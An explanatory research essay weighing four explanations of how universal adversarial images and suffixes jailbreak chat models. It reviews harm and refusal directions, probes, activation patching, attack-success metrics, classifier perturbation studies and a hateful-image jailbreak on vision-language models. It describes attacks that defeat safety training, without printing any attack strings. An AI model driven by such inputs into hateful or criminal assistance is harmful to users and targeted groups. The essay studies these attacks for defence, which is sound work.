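# Do adversarial inputs carry a general harmfulness that models attach to any request?

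## The hypothesis and its rivals

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. An adversarial input is an image or text optimized to make a model behave in a way its developers tried to prevent. A program alters pixels or words, checks whether the unwanted behaviour has become more likely, and keeps the alterations that helped. The result often looks like noise or gibberish. Adversarial text is usually a suffix, a string that the attacker appends to the user's request. Adversarial images are used against vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

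Some adversarial inputs are universal, meaning that one input works on many requests or images, including ones not used to make it. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, optimized a single image to make a model produce 66 derogatory sentences about a gender, a race and humankind, aiming to tune the model into what they called a "jailbroken" mode. The image also made the model far more willing to answer requests on other subjects, including one for instructions on murder. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found something similar in text. They optimized 1,200 suffixes for a small Google model, each for one harmful request, and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%.

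The attacker fixes such an input before anyone pairs it with a new request. It cannot contain the details of a murder plan, a fraud scheme and every other answer it elicits, so those details must come from the request and from what the model learned in training. The input adds something that helps elicit all of these answers, but what it adds is still an open question.

### Four explanations

Carried harmfulness is the hypothesis that an adversarial input puts the model in a generally harmful state with no specific goal, and that the request then supplies the goal. If the input contributes harmfulness of its own, the model should show some even when the request is harmless.

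Under the suppressed-refusal hypothesis, the adversarial input switches off refusal while the model still registers the request as harmful. The model could already answer the request, and the input adds nothing harmful to it.

Under the suppressed recognition hypothesis, the failure happens earlier. The input stops the model from recognizing the request as harmful, so the model's refusal mechanism isn't triggered, even though it still works.

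Under pushed compliance, both remain intact. The input adds a pull toward answering any request, and this pull outweighs the tendency to refuse.

The carried-harmfulness hypothesis has a difficulty that its rivals lack. A safety-trained model that registers more harm should refuse more, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, got models to treat harmless requests as harmful by strengthening an internal harm signal. If the hypothesis is right, the "generally harmful state" therefore has to be something closer to a readiness to write harmful text, rather than recognition of a harmful request. Measuring recognition would then test the hypothesis only indirectly.

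### Reading harm and refusal inside a model

Telling the explanations apart takes measurements from inside the model. The models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and process them in a stack of layers. For each token the transformer keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the update for token $j$ at layer $\ell$ is

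$$h_j^{(\ell)} = h_j^{(\ell-1)} + a_j^{(\ell)} + m_j^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $m$ comes from a small network that works on each token separately, and $a$ comes from attention. Only attention moves information between tokens, and in chat models it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones, so an adversarial input can affect the rest of the conversation only through attention.

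Two positions in the prompt matter most. The first is the last token of the request, where the model first has the whole request available. The second is the last of the template tokens, which are the fixed tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the first position and refusal at the second. In a forum summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, they explain that they chose these positions because models refused harmful requests much less often when the template tokens were missing.

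Researchers usually find the signal itself by difference in means. They run a set of prompts $D_+$ that has some property and a set $D_-$ that lacks it, average the residual stream over each set at one layer and one token position $t$, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad \mu_{\pm} = \frac{1}{|D_{\pm}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\pm}} h_t^{(\ell)}(p)$$

The result $v$ is a direction in the residual stream. A new prompt's score measures how far its residual stream points in that direction, for instance by the dot product $v \cdot h_t^{(\ell)}$. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this formula to compute two directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position. They call the direction from the last request token the harmfulness direction and the one from a template token the refusal direction.

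The labels "harm" and "refusal" therefore come from what happens when someone manipulates the directions, since they cannot come from the formula. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) stopped 13 open chat models from refusing by erasing one direction, but allowed that the direction might really stand for "harm" or "danger".

A linear probe is a related tool. It is a simple classifier that someone trains to predict a property from the residual stream:

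$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $g$ turns the sum into a label or a probability. Probes leave the model as it is. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes them as measuring only how well a flat boundary separates the classes at a given layer. High accuracy means that the information is there to extract. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, it does not follow that the model uses that information in deciding what to do.

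A worse problem is that a harm probe may not be detecting harm. The forum post *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* reports probe scores of about 0.9 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on checkpoints from near the start of training, when the model had learned almost nothing. Certain words in the prompts were probably enough to produce those scores. *False Sense of Security* (2025) traces much of the performance of such probes to trigger words and the way instructions are phrased. In one comparison, accuracy fell from 100% on AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, to 27.5% on a version that controlled for those patterns.

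Kwon (2026) reports more encouraging results for a harm probe in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*. Only 12% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, were flagged as harmful. But the probe's average score was 0.97 on unsafe requests phrased like those in AdvBench and 0.49 on unsafe requests worded differently. A low harm score on a prompt with an adversarial suffix could therefore mean that the model no longer detects the harm, or only that the gibberish suffix makes the prompt unlike the probe's training data.

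### Changing the internal state

To find out whether a signal does anything, one has to change it. Adding a direction means pushing the residual stream along it during a run, with a strength $\alpha$ that the experimenter picks. Removing it means subtracting whatever part of the residual stream lies along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \qquad\text{(adding)}, \qquad\qquad h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v \qquad\text{(removing)}$$

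The refusal direction is so named because adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests and removing it stops the model refusing harmful ones. Both operations need a control, since any large enough change to a model's activations can alter its behavior. When Kwon tried to restore refusal in an attacked model, adding the harm direction succeeded on 48% of harmful requests, while random directions of the same size, orthogonal to it, succeeded on 14% on average. The 34-point difference is the evidence for an effect specific to the harm direction.

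Activation patching copies a model's internal activations from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The experimenter picks two prompts that differ in one respect, saves the activations from a run on the first, then overwrites chosen activations with the saved ones during a run on the second and looks at how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a simple example in which the first prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the second is "The Colosseum is in". If the second run ends in "Paris" after the patch, the patched activation was enough to make the model respond as if the prompt named the Eiffel Tower.

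Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the state it replaces was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. They also point out that a patch can only detect what differs between the two prompts.

To test adversarial inputs, Ben-Tov and colleagues took a run in which the attack worked, saved the attention output at the template tokens, and inserted it into a run where an attack on the same request failed. If the second run then gives a harmful answer, the attack acts through those tokens. This wouldn't show that the attack suppresses refusal, because the patch carries over all of the attention's output there, which could equally contain a pull toward answering or a harmful state.

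Patches can also mislead by disrupting a model's computation. Kwon replaced the state at the start of an attacked model's answer with the average state from harmful requests, and refusal returned in 100% of cases. An average state from harmless requests restored refusal just as well, so the patch had only disrupted the behavior the attack caused. According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), altered states often fall outside the range a network normally produces. They can then activate pathways that normal inputs don't, producing results that seem to confirm a hypothesis.

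### Attack success rate

Most experiments on adversarial inputs report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge, human or automatic, counts as answered harmfully. With $n$ requests and up to $K$ tries at each, a common form is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge passes at least one of the } K \text{ answers to request } i\big]$$

An attack's measured success depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models. One attack translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model graded how specific and convincing the answers were. Of 50 answers inspected, all from one model, 31 had just translated the request back into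 English.

Judges also err at different rates on different models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected rate for single tries as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is now the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their worked case two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates still come out at 46% and 60%, because the judge errs in different directions. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that gibberish suffixes are especially prone to this, since they may confuse a model into rambling answers that judges mistake for successes. That would inflate the figures for exactly the inputs at issue here.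 *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false positive rates for this reason, alongside accuracy.

The number of tries also matters. If each try has probability $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. An attack that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each without any attack, the stricter judge counted half of the requests as answered harmfully. Some requests labeled harmful are also harmless. For example, Chouldechova and colleagues found one test set that included a question about how adult websites charge subscribers.

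Testing a single model is a further limit, because learning which attack works best on it may tell us little about models in general. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) trained small models that differed only in random choices during the first stage of training. The most effective of 91 attack templates on one model was also the most effective on another in just 27% of pairs.

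Even a perfect success rate, though, would do little to distinguish between the four explanations, since they all predict an increase. Scoring refusal and harm in the output separately, as Arditi and colleagues did, helps somewhat, because a model can stop refusing without writing anything harmful.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | (a) Harm signal, harmful request | (b) Refusal signal, harmful request | (c) Output when the request is harmless | (d) Effect when refusal is already gone |
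|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried harmfulness | Stays high or rises | No firm prediction | Harmful content that nobody asked for | Answers still become more harmful |
| Suppressed refusal | Stays high | Falls | Ordinary answer | None |
| Suppressed recognition | Falls | Falls, as a result | Ordinary answer | Little, perhaps fewer warnings |
| Pushed compliance | Stays high | Stays high, but the pull outweighs it | Ordinary answer, and fewer refusals of any kind | Little, perhaps fewer evasive answers |

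The harm signal (a) can distinguish suppressed recognition from the other explanations, but cannot distinguish those from one another. It also cannot detect the effect of an input that comes after the point of measurement, because attention only carries information forward. A suffix placed after the request, for example, cannot change the reading at the request's last token. Kwon makes this point about attacks that dictate the opening of the model's answer, where the harm reading on the prompt is by construction the same with and without the attack. An intact harm signal is therefore evidence against suppressed recognition only if it is measured after the adversarial input, as is usually the case with images.

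The refusal signal (b) may not separate suppressed refusal from pushed compliance. The refusal direction is the difference between prompts that models mostly refuse and prompts that they mostly answer, so a pull toward answering could also lower the score on that direction. Adding the refusal direction back is a better test. If the input only switched refusal off, adding the usual amount should restore it. Needing more than that would suggest that something is also pushing the model toward compliance.

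Harmless requests (c) best separate carried harmfulness from its rivals, because none of the rivals predicts a harmful answer to a harmless question. But if the makers optimized the input to produce hateful text, a hateful answer may only reflect that optimization. Another kind of harm would be better evidence.

Testing prediction (d) requires two changes at once, adding the adversarial input and removing refusal. Measuring each alone is not enough, because the effect of changing one part of a model may be different once another part has changed, and experiments that alter one part at a time generally cannot detect this. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) explain this problem for patching in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the kind of interaction they looked for was over ten times more visible when they changed both parts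 together. Interactions can also be small enough to ignore. In one well-studied circuit of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, altering an upstream component changed the effect of another component by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

Chua and colleagues have shown that an attack can lower a model's harm signal or its refusal signal without lowering the other. They tried three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a later Meta model. Giving the model a persona lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high. Rewording the request lowered the harm signal while the refusal signal stayed active, and disguising the request as computer code lowered both. None of these attacks used an optimized image or suffix, so the results don't settle this question, but they suggest that one explanation may not fit every attack.

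### An invented example

In this made-up example, a model has a harm score and a refusal score, both from 0 to 10, and normally refuses when the refusal score is above 5. A user asks it for a phishing email, which is harmful, and a soup recipe, which is not. An image then makes it write the phishing email.

| Condition | Phishing email: harm / refusal | Soup recipe: harm / refusal | Reply to the soup request |
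|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial image | 8 / 7 | 1 / 1 | A recipe |
| Image, carried harmfulness | 9 / not fixed | 4 / not fixed | A recipe with tips on poisoning a guest |
| Image, suppressed refusal | 8 / 2 | 1 / 0 | A recipe |
| Image, suppressed recognition | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | A recipe |
| Image, pushed compliance | 8 / 7 | 1 / 1 | A recipe |

A laboratory that recorded only whether the model wrote the phishing email would get the same result in all four attacked rows. Suppose it also measures the internal scores and finds a harm score of 8 and a refusal score of 2 for the phishing email, and the model still writes an ordinary soup recipe. If the harm score can be trusted, this rules out suppressed recognition. Carried harmfulness looks doubtful because the soup recipe is normal. Suppressed refusal fits the results, but so does a pull toward answering that lowers the refusal score as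 a side effect.

The laboratory now removes the refusal direction and has a grader rate how harmful each phishing email is, again from 0 to 10. A success rate would be too coarse, since nearly every request may already count as a success once refusal is removed. The rating is 0 with neither change, because the model refuses, and 6 with either the image or the removal of refusal alone. If both together also give 6, the image adds nothing once refusal is removed, as suppressed refusal predicts. If both together give 9, the image has some effect besides defeating refusal. The extra 3 points could come from carried harmfulness or from a pull toward answering that makes the email more complete. Asking for a soup recipe again, with refusal still removed, would help distinguish these explanations, because only carried harmfulness should make the recipe harmful.

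## Universal perturbations in image classifiers

The idea that a universal input has content of its own comes from research on image classifiers, networks that take a picture and output one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the pixels, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Researchers at first computed a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation $v$ that would work on nearly all of them:

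$$\lVert v \rVert_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mu}\big[\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $x$ is an image drawn from the distribution $\mu$ of natural images, $\hat{k}$ gives the classifier's label, $\xi$ limits the size of the perturbation, and $\delta$ is the share of images that may keep their label.

They found such perturbations for all six networks they tested. The networks sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. The perturbations changed no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. On 50,000 images that had not been used to make them, they changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of labels, depending on the network. Perturbations made for one network also changed between 39% and 74% of labels on other networks. A perturbation made from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed over 30% of labels on new images.

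Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained this geometrically. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and every image has a shortest route across the nearest boundary. These routes cluster in a small subspace rather than pointing in unrelated directions, so a single small perturbation can push most images across a boundary. On one network, a random perturbation changed 10% of labels, a random perturbation of the same size from within that subspace changed nearly 38%, and the optimized perturbation changed about 85%.

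This explains how one perturbation can work on many images, but not whether the perturbation itself contains meaningful content. A result from one network hints that it may. Perturbed images from many different classes mostly received the same few "dominant" labels, although the perturbation wasn't optimized to produce those labels.

### Comparing the image, the perturbation and their sum

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, measured what each part contributes. Before choosing a label, a classifier computes a score for every class, called a logit. They ran the network three times, on an image $a$, on a perturbation $b$, and on the sum $c = a + b$. This gave three lists of logits, $L_a$, $L_b$ and $L_c$. They then computed the Pearson correlation of each part's list with the list for the sum:

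$$r(L_a, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}, \qquad r(L_b, L_c) = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_b, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_b}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists rise and fall together, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The part with the higher correlation counts as dominant.

To check the measure, they added pairs of ordinary photographs together. In 445 of 1,000 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of these cases. In the other 555 pairs, the sum's label matched neither photograph's, and the two correlations were closer together.

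The paper's supplement gives figures for one image on each of three networks. Each cell in the table lists the image's correlation with the sum, then the perturbation's. "Targeted" means the perturbation was optimized to produce one chosen label, which was "sea lion" for the first two images and "fig" for the third.

| What Zhang and colleagues added to the image | Lorikeet (VGG19) | Space shuttle (ResNet152) | Water tower (AlexNet) |
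|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 / 0.21 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.56 |
| Universal perturbation, targeted | 0.06 / 0.95 | −0.12 / 0.91 | 0.10 / 0.89 |
| Universal perturbation, untargeted | 0.14 / 0.84 | −0.04 / 0.76 | 0.25 / 0.62 |
| Single-image perturbation, targeted | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.42 / 0.37 |
| Single-image perturbation, untargeted | 0.95 / −0.01 | 0.94 / −0.11 | 0.98 / 0.06 |

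When the targeted universal perturbation was added to the lorikeet image, the network labelled it a sea lion with 100% confidence. The logits were almost the same as for the perturbation alone, and the lorikeet image contributed about as little as random noise normally does. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe universal perturbations as features and images as noise to them, the reverse of how adversarial examples are usually described.

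Perturbations made for a single image show the opposite pattern. An untargeted one changed the lorikeet's label to "macaw", yet the full set of logits still had a correlation of 0.95 with those for the original image, and almost none with those for the perturbation alone. Zhang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the perturbation forms features only in combination with the image it was made for. The targeted single-image perturbations fit this interpretation less well, and for the water tower the two correlations are nearly equal. Because the table covers only one image per network, it is good evidence for the direction of the contrast but not for its typical size.

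Part of the result also follows from the perturbation being universal. If it makes the network label nearly every image a sea lion, the output can't depend much on the image. It also isn't very surprising that the network labels the perturbation alone a sea lion, since an empty background is in a sense one more image. The untargeted perturbations are better evidence because they also dominated the output, even though nobody had chosen a label for them.

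Some other experiments are a harder test of whether images are only background noise to the perturbation. If they are, the choice of photographs used to make it shouldn't matter much. Zhang and colleagues made targeted perturbations for eight classes with ImageNet photographs and with three unrelated collections. One network, VGG16, classified 75.0% of test images as the target class when the perturbations were made with ImageNet, and between 73.4% and 75.1% when they were made with the other collections.

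Plain white backgrounds, however, did not work. The network labelled the resulting perturbation a sea lion on its own, but adding it to photographs made VGG19 label only 0.1% of them as sea lions. An input can therefore have content that a network recognizes in isolation but not when the input is combined with others. Some images also keep their label under a targeted universal perturbation. For one such photograph, of a pineapple, the correlations were 0.85 for the image and 0.28 for the perturbation. The same photograph also dominated a picture of a jeep when the two were combined.

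The content of the perturbations turned out to be largely specific to the network they were made for. When Zhang and colleagues tried their sea lion perturbations on other networks, the perturbations still changed between 35% and 60% of labels, excluding two closely related networks. But they produced the label "sea lion" less than 2% of the time, so an attack that works on other networks does not necessarily carry the same content there.

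A faint perturbation can influence a classifier's output more than the photograph it is added to. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to frequency, because classifiers are highly sensitive to fine, rapidly varying detail, which people barely notice.

### Are they features?

Calling perturbations "features" puts this work into an older dispute about why adversarial examples exist. One side regarded them as bugs, odd failures of a particular network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that they exploit patterns that really do help to classify images but that small changes can reverse. In the simplest case, with two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is a function $f$ of the image. It is useful if it correlates with the label,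 and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features. They took an image, say of a dog, perturbed it until a classifier called it a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set with randomly chosen target classes, so the labels looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 87.9% from a reduced version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% after normal training. Since the perturbations were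 almost the only link between image and label, they must have held real information about the classes.

Zhang and colleagues partly disagree. They accept that an image combined with a perturbation made for it contains features of the target class, but they find no such features in the perturbation alone. The two results are compatible, because Ilyas and colleagues trained their classifiers only on perturbed images, not on isolated perturbations. There is less disagreement about universal perturbations. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) present *Universal Adversarial Perturbations are Not Bugs, They are Features*, a shorter version of the correlation study, as an extension of the older view.

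Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that universal perturbations are also features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. They are useful for classifying ordinary images, though much less so than single-image perturbations. Park and colleagues repeated the mislabelling experiment on ten broad ImageNet classes. Training on single-image perturbations gave 74.5% accuracy on normal images, and training on universal ones gave 23.2%, where guessing would give 10%. Universal perturbations also transferred less well to other networks. Some of the 23.2% could have come from faint traces of visible, robust features. To check this, they used slightly different perturbations and arranged the labels so that the visible content pointed to the wrong class. Accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1% but stayed above chance, so such traces can't account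 for all of it.

The signal fell off quickly as each perturbation had to work on more images:

| Images each perturbation had to work on | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

Universal perturbations look more meaningful to people than single-image perturbations do. Park and colleagues cut universal perturbations into random patches and tested each one separately. The patches that fooled the network most often also looked most like the target class, such as a faint bird's head. They call this semantic locality. Single-image perturbations have no recognizable patches. Universal perturbations are also fairly insensitive to position, which is called spatial invariance. Shifting a single-image perturbation by more than eight pixels reduced its success to chance, while shifted universal perturbations kept some of their effect.

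Spatial invariance is weaker evidence for content than it may appear. As Park and colleagues point out, a shifted photograph is still a natural photograph, so anything that works on nearly all photographs should tolerate shifting. Semantic locality has no such simple explanation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had earlier made several universal perturbations for one network, found that they barely overlapped pixel by pixel, and concluded that they were diverse. Park and colleagues think those perturbations more likely share much the same content, since their own perturbations showed similar patterns in different arrangements.

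The bird's head also makes it harder to separate fragile patterns from meaningful ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggested that many fragile features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features should count as features, arguing that a network should be able to learn good representations from real features alone.

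More recently, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) finds that both sides of the original dispute were partly right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues attacked one network and tested each successful perturbation on four others that differed only in their random starting point. If it had little effect on those four, they counted it as a bug of the attacked network. About 40% of successful perturbations were bugs in this sense when pixels could change by at most 3 on the 255-point scale, but only 0.2% were at a limit of 8. These perturbations were made for single images from CIFAR-10, so the figures don't settle what universal perturbations are, but those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and of Zhang had a limit of 10, above both of these limits.

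I think much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "feature".

Zhang and colleagues define a feature as whatever determines the network's output, while Ilyas and colleagues define it as a pattern that helps to classify ordinary images. Universal perturbations fit the first definition very well and the second poorly. An input can therefore control a network's output while containing little real information about the class it makes the network predict.

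### How far the analogy reaches

The classifier results make it more plausible that adversarial inputs carry a general harmfulness. They show that a fixed input can have content that does not depend on what accompanies it, and that presenting the input alone can reveal this content. The corresponding test for a language model is to pair the adversarial input with a harmless request.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to how universality arises. In classifiers, perturbations made for one image fooled the network on far fewer other images than universal perturbations of the same size. Yet Ben-Tov and colleagues' strongest suffixes worked on many requests, even though each was made for only one. Either those suffixes gained content of their own without being made to work on many requests, or they work broadly for another reason, such as how much of the model's attention they capture.

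A bigger difference is in the output. A universal perturbation makes a classifier output the perturbation's own class, so it labels both the lorikeet and the space shuttle as sea lions. A language model given an adversarial input still answers the particular request. If the adversarial input dominated the request as the perturbation dominates the image, every user would get much the same text. Dominance alone therefore can't explain these attacks, because the model must still use the content of the request.

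An adversarial input may dominate only part of the computation and leave the topic to the request. This doesn't favour carried harmfulness, because the dominated part could be a general harmfulness or just the choice between refusing and answering, as suppressed refusal and pushed compliance would have it. Image classifiers can't be used to decide between these, since they have no refusal to switch off. The correlation measure, which researchers have since used on text, has the same limit. A high correlation between a suffix and the model's internal state would show that the suffix largely determines that state, but not whether the state is a harmful one.

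## An image trained on hateful text that weakens other refusals

The strongest case that adversarial inputs carry a general harmfulness is the image that Qi and colleagues optimized on 66 derogatory sentences. The optimization did not reward answering harmful requests or avoiding refusals, so the model's greater willingness to answer such requests was a by-product of making it more hateful. This is what one would expect if the image carried a general harmfulness.

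LLaMA-1, an early Meta model without safety training, had written the 66 sentences. Of these, 21 attacked a gender, 28 a race and 17 humankind as a whole. Qi and colleagues attacked three vision-language models, making separate images for each. Two, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, are built on Vicuna, a language model that learned to refuse by imitating ChatGPT conversations. The third, LLaVA, used Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained much more thoroughly to refuse. All three are small open models from 2023, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

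### What the image changed

For the main test, Qi and colleagues wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled ten answers to each from MiniGPT-4, and read the answers themselves. Only two of the categories, attacks on identity groups and malice toward humankind, matched the subjects of the training sentences; the others were disinformation and violence or crime. The adversarial images differed in how far their pixels could depart from an ordinary photograph of a panda. The unaltered photograph served as the baseline, which is better than using no image because even ordinary and blank images can make a model refuse less often.

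The table gives the percentage of answers that complied harmfully.

| Input added to the instruction | Identity attacks | Malice toward humankind | Disinformation | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 26.2 | 20.0 | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Adversarial image, small change | 61.5 | 50.0 | 58.9 | 80.0 |
| Adversarial image, medium change | 70.0 | 73.3 | 74.4 | 87.3 |
| Adversarial image, large change | 77.7 | 53.3 | 84.4 | 81.3 |
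| Adversarial image, no limit | 78.5 | 63.3 | 91.1 | 84.0 |
| Adversarial text | 58.5 | 26.7 | 68.9 | 24.0 |

With no limit on the pixels, the image added 52 and 43 points in the two categories that matched its training text, and 42 and 34 points in the two that didn't. The effect went beyond repeating the training sentences, since even within identity attacks the model insulted groups that weren't in them, including Muslims and people with disabilities.

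However, MiniGPT-4 already complied with about half of the instructions on disinformation and violence when shown the panda, so a weak push of any kind might have been enough to overcome the remaining refusals. The percentages in the column on malice toward humankind are consistent with a total of only 30 answers, or three instructions. This small sample probably explains why the rate jumps around as the image gets stronger.

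A larger test used 1,225 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. Qi and colleagues scored the outputs with Perspective API, a Google classifier that detects several kinds of toxic language. With the strongest image for each model, the share of outputs with at least one kind rose from 34.8% to 67.2% on MiniGPT-4, from 34.2% to 61.3% on InstructBLIP, and from 9.2% to 52.3% on LLaVA. LLaVA had the largest rise, although it had the most safety training of the three.

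Some kinds of toxicity rose more than others. On MiniGPT-4, the same image raised identity attacks almost sixfold, from 2.7% to 15.9%, and threats about threefold, from 2.0% to 6.6%. Profanity doubled. Sexually explicit text, which has little to do with the training sentences, rose only from 12.2% to 16.9%. The image seems to have made the model more likely to produce toxic text in general, and much more likely to produce the kind the image was trained on.

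Qi and colleagues also gave MiniGPT-4 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 9.4% of the answers with an ordinary image and up to 24.7% with an adversarial one. Some of the flagged answers contained sexual content or self-harm instructions, which were absent from the training sentences, and Qi and colleagues take this as further evidence that the attack is universal. But the numbers are small. With the most effective image, answers flagged for self-harm rose from none to about nine in 1,000, and those flagged for sexual content rose from 18 to 26. Flags for hate and harassment rose far more. This difference is only weak evidence against the idea that the image carries a general harmfulness, since few of the prompts may have asked about self-harm.

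### The same sentences used to make adversarial text

The bottom row of the first table comes from a comparison with text. Qi and colleagues used the same 66 sentences to optimize a string of text that took up as many tokens as the image. The search took about twelve times as much computation, and the sentences were still less likely with the text than with the images. They conclude that text attacks are weaker, but say that better search methods might narrow the gap.

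A more relevant result, which the paper doesn't discuss, is that the adversarial text roughly halved compliance on violence and crime, from 50.1% to 24.0%. On RealToxicityPrompts, the text produced toxic output 54.8% of the time, about the same as the faintest adversarial image, at 53.6%. That image raised compliance on violence to 80.0%, so the drop with the text was not simply because it had failed to make the model toxic.

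So two inputs built from the same hateful sentences made the model about equally toxic but had opposite effects on how often it helped with violence. If a single general harmfulness caused both the toxic language and the compliance, the two should have risen together. The gibberish might have confused the model so much that it wrote useless answers to the instructions, which the human readers would not have counted as harmful. Still, the result is a reason not to treat toxic language as a measure of how readily a model helps with harm.

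### The "jailbroken mode"

Qi and colleagues explain their result by analogy with prompt tuning. People usually adapt a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its weights. Prompt tuning leaves the weights unchanged and instead trains an input placed before the user's text. This input can change the model's behaviour about as much as fine-tuning, and a small number of examples can be enough to train it.

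Optimizing an adversarial image is technically the same procedure with a malicious aim. On this account, the 66 sentences are examples of how the model would write in a "jailbroken mode". The image moves the model into that mode, and the model generalizes from the examples as it would after fine-tuning. If a user then requests a conspiracy theory, for example, the model answers in the same mode.

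This is close to carried harmfulness, but the word "mode" leaves open what the model has learned from the examples. The sentences are hateful, and they are also text that a safety-trained model would normally not produce. An image that makes them likely could put the model into a harmful state, or it could just undo the effects of safety training, which would be suppressed refusal. The source of the sentences makes the second possibility more plausible. LLaMA-1 wrote them, and Vicuna is a safety-trained descendant of LLaMA. Making Vicuna more likely to produce these sentences may partly have meant making it behave like LLaMA-1, which never learned to refuse.

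The analogy with fine-tuning works against the hypothesis in another way. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2024) points to earlier findings that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless text can accidentally weaken its refusals. If an adversarial image acts like fine-tuning, it might weaken refusals whatever text it was trained on. The hatefulness of the 66 sentences would then explain the hateful outputs but not the extra compliance.

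Qi and colleagues looked only at what the models wrote in response to prompts meant to elicit harmful or toxic text. Their results can't show whether the models still registered a request as harmful, or whether the image would make them write something harmful in reply to an innocent question.

### Continuing hateful text and starting it

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, argue that this kind of image does not really break a model's safety training. Their argument starts from how a language model assigns a probability to a sentence. For an image $x$ and a sentence $y$ of $N$ tokens,

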